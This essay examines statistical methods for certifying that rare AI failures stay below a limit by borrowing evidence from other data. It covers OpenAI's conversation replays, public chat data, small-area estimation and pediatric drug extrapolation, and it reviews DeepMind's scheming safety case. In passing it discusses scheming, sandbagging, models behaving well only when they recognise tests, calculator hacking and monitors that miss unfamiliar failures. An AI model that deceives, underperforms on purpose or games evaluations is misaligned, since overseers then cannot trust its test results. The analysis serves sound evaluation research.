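For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations through both models and compared the results, so that errors in the simulation partly cancelled. It predicted that disallowed mental-health responses would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The relative change is again easier to trust than the rates. The 0.03% for GPT-5.5 is about six times the real rate measured for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had since changed the simulation, so it is unclear how much of the rise is real. The changes also prevented OpenAI from fairly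 checking its published forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had described the method as still experimental, with sometimes significant biases.

The previous model's rate also varies over time. In most categories, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI updated its system prompts during those weeks. Williams and colleagues suggest that replaying only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

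### The detection limit

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI had about 200,000 conversations from each of the three older models. A failure at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of that size, and 37% of such samples would not contain it.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times among about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out with 95% confidence any that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A retrospective audit of the simulation did find calculator hacking, but this is thin evidence for the assumption because calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in these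 releases.

These limits apply to the overall failure rate. If the target situation occurs in 1 in 10,000 messages, a sample of 200,000 contains only about 20 relevant ones, and finding no failures among them is still consistent with a 14% failure rate in that situation.

A developer also can't safely calculate the conditional rate by dividing overall failures by prevalence. Dividing GPT-5.4's 5.2 failures per 100,000 by OpenAI's 2025 prevalence estimate of 10 per 100,000 gives 52%, but the two numbers come from different traffic and use different definitions. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 20,000 would also account for nearly all of the 5.2 failures.

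A better approach is to select relevant conversations first and replay only those. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of this, similar to importance sampling, as future work. ChatGPT has so many users that OpenAI could easily replay 299 past messages with signs of psychosis or mania, or even 30,000, so the hard part would be detecting and grading them reliably. A smaller developer would still have too few relevant conversations, as would one whose agent seldom gets the chance to delete important records.

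### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's actions change files and other systems, so replaying them for real could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. They gave that model the original records, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then had a third model compare real and simulated records. It picked the simulated record as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked the extra information.

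This work comes closest to measuring rare, severe failures. In tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI graded misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

The value of the clean record at level 4 depends on the monitor that assigned the grades. On 21 real transcripts that staff had placed at level 3, the monitor gave at least that grade 97.6% of the time. To imitate a new kind of failure, OpenAI removed the description of a misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then gave level 3 to fewer than half of the cases that deserved it. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could easily have missed a severe failure of an unfamiliar kind. OpenAI notes in a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across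 settings.

### Borrowing from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Replaying WildChat to predict failures in current ChatGPT use relies on conversations from a different population, but OpenAI could check the predictions against its own data.

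Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The predicted rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI's page gives the same two figures. When two models were compared, predictions from WildChat were correct about which would fail less often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

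*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories, and 95% of its predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the errors are normally distributed on a natural-log scale, their standard deviation is about 1.2.

The commensurate prior requires this number. In the crisis example, the certificate for a 1% limit passed with a standard deviation of 1 and failed with 2, so it would probably pass with 1.2. But this value describes how rates differ between two sets of users, whereas the developer in the example wants to borrow evidence from conversations about suicidal thoughts to assess conversations about psychosis. None of these studies measured how rates differ between those two topics.

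The average also hides large differences between categories. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as in the rest. A few very large errors probably account for most of this difference, since nearly all predictions were within the factor of 11. WildChat contains little work by agents. It also contains few of the long exchanges in which a crisis might develop, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

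Testing a model on old conversations can reveal new faults. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the same rate as in real use, although they were recorded long before any model was known to do this.

### Sharing evidence across tasks

Survey statisticians often have many respondents in total but few in each district. *Small-area estimation* improves each district's estimate by using data from the others, with the same kind of shrinkage as a hierarchical model. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) applies it to AI tests by treating each type of task as a district.

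They used 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types and already knew which ones Microsoft's phi-4 model had answered correctly. They drew a random 10% of the questions, about 27 of each type, and used them to estimate the model's accuracy on every type. They repeated this 100 times and compared the estimates with the true values. The estimation methods could also use the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly as a measure of its difficulty.

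| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each type's own answers only | 8.2 |
| Adjusted for the difficulty of the sampled questions | 7.4 |
| Also shrunk towards the accuracy predicted from the type's average difficulty | 6.1 |
| Also using the grouping of types into five benchmarks | 5.9 |

The full method reduced the error by almost as much as doubling the number of questions would have. Each method's 95% intervals contained the true value 93 to 95% of the time.

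Pooling alone barely reduced the error when Kawano and colleagues shrank the estimates for all 34 types towards a common average, without using difficulty. The largest gains generally came from information about each type. A developer estimating failures in a rare kind of crisis conversation may similarly learn more from how often earlier models failed in that kind than from the average over all crises.

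Such information can also increase error. When Kawano and colleagues took a single weak model's answers at face value as predictions of phi-4's, the error rose from 8.2 to about 10.5 points. This increase disappeared when they used the data to decide how much weight to give the predictions.

In a second study, they estimated users' satisfaction with 68,371 chatbot responses in 63 groups. Their best method reduced the typical error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. These methods require random sampling. When they sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of other responses, the estimates were biased, and collecting more labels didn't help. A developer who relies on complaints or flagged conversations has the same problem.

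Developers can also use data from other tasks to learn about the grader instead of the failure rate. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use other tasks to learn how an AI grader's scores relate to human judgements. They then correct the result with human labels from the target task alone, so the estimate stays valid even if the tasks differ. Averaging the corrections across tasks would introduce bias. In the crisis example, clinicians' ratings of conversations about suicide could help calibrate a grader for conversations about psychosis, but clinicians would still have to rate some of the psychosis conversations.

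### Tests on ordinary accuracy

None of these studies tests sharing evidence across tasks on rare, severe failures. Kawano and colleagues measured accuracy and satisfaction, and Emmenegger and colleagues measured how much chatbots' answers about an election changed depending on what the chatbots were told about the user. Kawano and colleagues suggest that their method may be even more useful for rare outcomes, but they didn't test this.

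The standard small-area model would need changes first because, like the *t*-test, it treats a group with no failures as perfectly measured, so it borrows no information from other groups to estimate that group's failure rate. With 27 cases and a failure rate of 1%, a group has a 76% chance of showing no failures. A model that works with the counts themselves avoids this error.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use such a model to predict long-run reliability from a few attempts, including the chance that a system gets the same task right 60 times in a row. Using five attempts per task, they estimated this chance and a related measure with an average error of 1.4 percentage points on 3,600 science questions, compared with 13.7 points for a simple calculation. On sets of 30 to 53 mathematics problems, the error was 5 to 7 points. The tests covered only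 reasoning problems, and even the smallest error is larger than a 1% limit.

Testers can also use a hierarchical model to decide when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a rule that ends testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine experiments, the rule cut the planned trials by 57 to 97% with little change in the scores. Its usual setting allows an interval five percentage points wide, far too wide to certify that a rate is below 1%. When the measured rate falls below 1%, the rule requires an interval five times narrower. The lowest rate in the main experiments was about 5%, so they never triggered this stricter requirement, but Pilditch examined it separately.

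A small simulation in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) shows how easily the prior can determine the result. Two models had identical scores on two large tasks, but on a third, model B answered 115 of 200 questions correctly and model A answered 100. An analysis without a prior was inconclusive about which model was better overall, while a hierarchical model correctly ranked B higher. But its priors carried as much weight as about 4,000 answers per task, and they already put B's accuracy at 52.5% and A's at 50%. It would therefore have ranked B higher even if the two models had scored the same on all three tasks.

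## When borrowing becomes unsafe extrapolation

A developer who has seen 1,000 clean conversations about suicidal thoughts and 20 clean ones about psychosis can use several of the methods above to calculate a failure rate below 1% for psychosis. The result supports a certificate only if five premises are true:

1. Failures have the same causes in the source and the target.
2. The source covers the conditions found in the target.
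3. The developer chose the source before seeing its results.
4. The system behaves in tests as it does in use.
5. The target data could have exposed a serious difference.

Borrowing becomes unsafe when the certificate depends on a premise that nobody has checked. The calculation gives the same answer whether the premise is true or false, so it cannot be used to detect a false premise.

### A drug that lowered the same hormone in children

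About half of children on dialysis have overactive parathyroid glands, which release too much of a hormone that controls calcium. The drug cinacalcet lowers the hormone, but it can also lower calcium in the blood. *Cinacalcet studies in pediatric subjects with secondary hyperparathyroidism receiving dialysis* (Warady, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes the paediatric programme run by the drug's manufacturer, Amgen. Amgen had few children to study, so the programme included a Bayesian analysis that inferred the drug's effect in children from three adult trials and two paediatric studies.

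The benefit seemed to carry over. In a trial of 43 children, the hormone fell by at least 30% in 12 of the 22 on cinacalcet, compared with 4 of the 21 on placebo. But a 14-year-old in the trial died, after which Amgen suspended its paediatric studies and the FDA placed them on hold (FDA, 2013). Warady and colleagues describe the hold as partial and say it lasted 14 months. The patient had severely low calcium at the time of death. Several causes contributed, and the investigators could not exclude cinacalcet as one of them.

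The extrapolation didn't cause the death, since it came later and used data from the halted trial. But evidence of benefit in adults could not have shown whether the drug would harm children. Low calcium was a known hazard from the adult trials and from *An open-label study to evaluate a single-dose of cinacalcet*, in which 6 of 12 children developed it. Neither source could show how often low calcium would be fatal in children who took rising doses for months. If the risk of death were 1%, there would have been an 11% chance of at least one death among the 12 children, and a 20% chance among the 22 in the later trial. A later review, *Safety of cinacalcet in children and adolescents*, puts the rate of fatal events at 0.2%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 3.1%, so the risk is still uncertain.

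After the hold, Amgen introduced stricter rules for reducing or withholding doses. In the next trial, 23 of 25 treated children had at least one dose reduced or withheld. By weeks 17 to 20, the hormone had fallen by at least 30% in 22% of the cinacalcet group, compared with 32% of children on standard care alone. The adult evidence came from adequate doses, which the new rules often prevented children from reaching. An AI developer who adds a filter or new instructions after an incident has the same problem, because the earlier tests were run on a different system.

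### Harms that the source cannot contain

Tetracycline antibiotics can permanently discolour teeth that are still forming. Adults' teeth have already formed, so a million adult patients without this side effect would provide no evidence about the risk to children. A power prior with a weight of 0.1 would still count those adults as 100,000 children.

In *Expedited research and approval of medicines for drug-resistant bacterial infections in children*, Williams, Noel and colleagues (2026) note that two antibiotic classes, tetracyclines and fluoroquinolones, have known toxicities in children. They also warn that more of a drug may reach a newborn's brain because the blood–brain barrier is immature. They still favour extrapolating safety from adults for familiar classes, such as combinations based on penicillin-like drugs, and say that trials of four to six children per age group could supplement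 the adult data. Testing six children has a 47% chance of revealing a harm that affects one child in ten, and a 6% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred.

The safety claim would therefore rest almost entirely on the adult data and on what doctors know about the drug class. That is reasonable if many children have already taken drugs in the class, because experience with those drugs includes harms that only children can suffer. The claim is much weaker for a new class, a concern that Williams, Noel and colleagues acknowledge.

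A chatbot can also fail in ways that the source cannot contain. For example, it can fail a user with psychosis by agreeing with a delusion. Few conversations about suicidal thoughts contain delusions, so even a very long record of them without failures is weak evidence about whether a chatbot will agree with delusions.

Covariate shift, such as a different mix of short and long conversations, is easier to correct than outcome drift. Suppose the model fails in 0.1% of short conversations and 2% of long ones. If a tenth of source conversations are long, the source failure rate is 0.29%. If half of target conversations are long, an analyst can reweight the source data to match and estimate a target failure rate of 1.05%. Reweighting doesn't correct outcome drift. If the model fails in 10% of long conversations about psychosis, the true target rate is 5.05%, but the reweighted estimate is still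 1.05%.

Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, found outcome drift between two groups of patients with mild memory problems. Models fitted to the earlier group ranked patients in the later group well by their risk of dementia but systematically overestimated that risk. A developer who borrows data could make the more dangerous mistake of underestimating risk. A source can correctly show which conversations are hardest for a model and still give far too low a failure rate for all of them.

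### Choosing the source after the results

Developers can usually borrow from many sources, including other topics, older versions and public benchmarks. Suppose a developer has 100 conversations on each of ten related topics, and the model fails in 1% of conversations on every topic. Each topic has a 37% chance of showing no failures, so three or four topics will probably show none. If four show none and the developer borrows only from those, the 400 clean conversations give an upper bound of 0.75%, which is below the true rate of 1%. Including the other six topics would have corrected the error, but the developer could easily find reasons to call them less relevant.

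Choosing the prior in advance, as the FDA asks, doesn't fully protect against this, because a company often knows the source's results before it plans the new study. Someone who has not seen those results should choose the sources, as the HIV doctors did when they set a weight for the older children's data.

### A new model with its predecessor's scores

Developers may argue that a new model is safe because its benchmark scores match those of a predecessor that caused no known harm. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the existing system in such comparisons has often never been formally certified. In those cases, showing that the new model is no worse doesn't establish that either model is acceptable.

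A new model can match the old model's overall score and still be worse in the target situation. Suppose 12 of 1,000 test questions concern psychosis. The old model passes 950 questions, including all 12 on psychosis. The new model fails those 12 but passes 12 others that the old model failed, so it also scores 95%.

Benchmark averages can hide this kind of change. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in the average score was about 0.7 percentage points, while the median of the average size of the change per question was about 6.8 points. This shows that a stable average can conceal large changes on individual questions. It doesn't show how often this happens when a developer replaces one model with another, because the experiment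 altered the questions rather than the models, and many of the combinations shared questions or involved related models. Reynolds adds that a question on which the system does badly both times counts as perfectly stable.

Google has applied a similar inference to models it has not yet tested. Its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model stays below a threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test will also stay below the critical level. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) object in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that some of these capabilities also make a model more useful, so Google is trying to increase them. The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level gives some protection, but only if capabilities grow slowly enough between tests.

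### Sound results that do not combine

Reynolds uses the term *projectibility* for whether a result from observed cases justifies a claim about particular unobserved ones. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations always fit several incompatible generalisations. For example, a thousand conversations about suicidal thoughts without an unsafe response fit both the claim that the model is safe in every crisis and the claim that it is safe only when users state the danger themselves. More conversations of the same kind would not show which claim is true.

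A safety argument usually needs several such steps. Reynolds's main point is that the whole argument can fail even when each step is sound. This can happen in two ways.

Sometimes the studies leave a step in the process untested. In Reynolds's example, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when it is given the relevant documents. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for documents itself. Neither study tests whether the application finds every important case. If the application misses a controlling precedent in a fifth of requests, and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both results remain true.

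Reynolds proposes describing the end of one study and the start of the next by the same five features: the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Any mismatch between the two descriptions needs its own evidence. Companies skipped this step when they claimed that their legal research tools were free of invented content because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found invented content in more than 17% of answers from two of the leading products.

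Even when all five features match, the results may not combine. Suppose an analyst knows how often systems with a given benchmark score produce defective drafts, and how often reviewers miss a defect. Multiplying the two seems to give the rate of defects in the final work. The correct formula is

final defect rate at a given score = (rate of defective drafts at that score) × (share of those defects that reviewers miss at that score)

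The analyst knows only the average share that reviewers miss across all systems. The figures below illustrate the error for two systems that each write 1,000 drafts.

| | Low-scoring system | High-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 180 | 20 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 176 | 4 |
| Final defects, predicted from the average catch rate | 18 | 2 |
| Actual final defects | 4 | 16 |

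Reviewers catch 180 of the 200 defects, or 90%, so the analyst predicts that a tenth of each system's defects will remain. But the low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which are easy to catch, while the high-scoring one mostly omits cases, which reviewers rarely notice. After review, the system with the better benchmark score therefore leaves four times as many defective memos. Terrosi and colleagues measured this kind of error in simulated cars, where the safety monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after the controller improved.

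A developer can avoid the chain by testing the final product on cases from the target situation. Reynolds calls this "replacement", because the direct test makes the benchmark unnecessary for that claim. It is the best solution when target cases are available, but a developer who needs to borrow has too few of them.

### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly in tests of both, so DeepMind concluded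 that the model almost certainly could not cause severe harm through scheming.

Real attempts by a model to sabotage its developer are extremely rare, and nobody has a sample of them, so all the evidence comes from substitutes. Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the argument. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the specific abilities tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

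One reason was limited coverage. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. If a model with dangerous awareness still had a 50% chance of failing each distinct test, independently of the others, it would fail all of them once in 2,048 times with eleven tests, but once in eight with three. The tests also took place mostly within single sessions, whereas a deployed agent might gather information about its situation over many.

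Another doubt was whether the model had shown its full abilities in tests. A model can deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and a scheming model would have a reason to. DeepMind acknowledged this limitation, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled out sandbagging. The untested premise here is nearly the same as the conclusion, because trusting the low scores already requires some confidence that the model was not hiding its abilities.

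The reviewers also disputed the assumed causes of severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million computers without any stealth. This accident is limited evidence against DeepMind's argument, which concerned deliberate covert action, but it shows that one accepted change can do enormous damage under ordinary oversight. A model with access to such a system might need to deceive people only once, which could require less than expert stealth.

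The review also has limits. The reviewers looked for reasons why the model might be unsafe, and they applied the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the document for one. DeepMind had already identified several of the weaknesses, and the reviewers praised it for publishing the argument and the tests. Their criticism is strongest where the claim goes beyond the evidence. Concluding that the model could not cause severe harm requires far more borrowing than concluding that it failed these tests.

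### What the target cases could have exposed

The remaining premise is easy to check with arithmetic. If the true failure rate in the target is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| True failure rate in the target | Cases needed for a 95% chance of a failure | Chance of a failure in 20 cases | Chance of a failure in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
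| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 29 | 88% | over 99.9% |

If the true failure rate is 1%, and that would be unacceptable, 20 target cases have only an 18% chance of including a failure. If no failure appears, adaptive methods may borrow more from the source. With fewer than about 299 target cases, 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% has to come partly from the source and the prior, and with 20 cases nearly all of it does.

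Scoring errors and recognisable tests increase the number of test cases needed. If graders catch only half the failures, detecting a 1% failure rate takes 598 cases. If the model instead recognises 60% of the tests and always behaves well in those, it takes 748. If it recognises all of them, no number of cases will reveal the failures.

Meeting this premise in full would make borrowing unnecessary, since 299 clean target cases would be enough to establish the 1% limit. With a smaller sample, the developer can still rely less on the source. After 59 clean target cases, a failure rate above 5% is unlikely, so the source is needed only to exclude rates between 1% and 5%. This is easier to defend than claiming that the target cannot differ from the source at all. The developer should state both percentages so that readers can judge whether a difference within that range is plausible.

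### The harm of refusing to borrow

Insisting on direct evidence also harms people. Williams, Noel and colleagues report that between 2000 and 2020, new injectable or intravenous antibiotics took up to 7.5 years to go from US approval for adults to approval for children, and that the delay did not shorten over that period. They say such delays cause many unnecessary deaths among newborns. Without a trial in children, doctors treating a child with a resistant infection must either withhold the new drug or give it without approval for children, and either choice relies on some assumption about how well the adult evidence applies.

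A simple expected-loss comparison shows when it is better to act on borrowed evidence. Let *q* be the probability that the source is misleading. The new option causes less expected harm than the existing one if

*q* < (existing rate − new rate if the source applies) / (new rate if it misleads − new rate if it applies)

The rates in this table are invented, and each row treats all its harms as equally bad.

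| Decision | Existing option | New option if the source applies | New option if the source misleads | Act if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic for a resistant infection: deaths | 30% | 20% | 35% | 67% |
| New chatbot version in crisis conversations: failures | 5% | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Agent that deletes records without asking: serious losses | 0.1% | 0.05% | 5% | 1% |

Acting on even doubtful evidence can be right when the existing option is very bad, but if that option is already safe, a small chance that the source is misleading is enough to rule out the change. A general policy for or against borrowing would get at least one of these decisions wrong.

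The comparison can justify deploying the new version but not certifying it. Suppose *q* is 15% for the chatbot. The new version's expected failure rate is then 3.85%, which is below 5%, so the developer should prefer it. But a certificate that the rate is at most 1% would have a 15% chance of being false.

In *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, Niazi (2026) makes a stronger case against further testing, arguing that a new trial is not worth running if the evidence is already so strong that the trial could hardly change the conclusion. Niazi's main example is biosimilars, near copies of existing biological drugs. Chemists can measure the copy's structure and activity directly, and doctors have long experience with the original. The argument is much weaker for the crisis chatbot. Twenty conversations would hardly change that conclusion either, but this is because the sample is small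 and the prior is strong. The calculation looks the same in both cases, so the confidence has to be justified by something outside it.

Monitoring can change the comparison more than any statistical method. Suppose the new chatbot version will handle 100,000 crisis conversations, and the developer would detect a 20% failure rate within the first 1,000 and restore the old version. If the source is misleading, the release then causes 150 extra failures instead of 15,000. If the source applies, the release prevents 4,000. With monitoring, releasing the new version causes less expected harm than keeping the old one unless *q*, the probability that the source is misleading, is above 96%. Without monitoring, the threshold is 21%.

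This depends on somebody noticing the failures in time. Williams, Noel and colleagues also rely on monitoring after approval, but note that a drug's long-term effects on newborns may not be apparent when doctors give it. Some harm is also permanent, since restoring the old version of an agent does not restore records the new one deleted.
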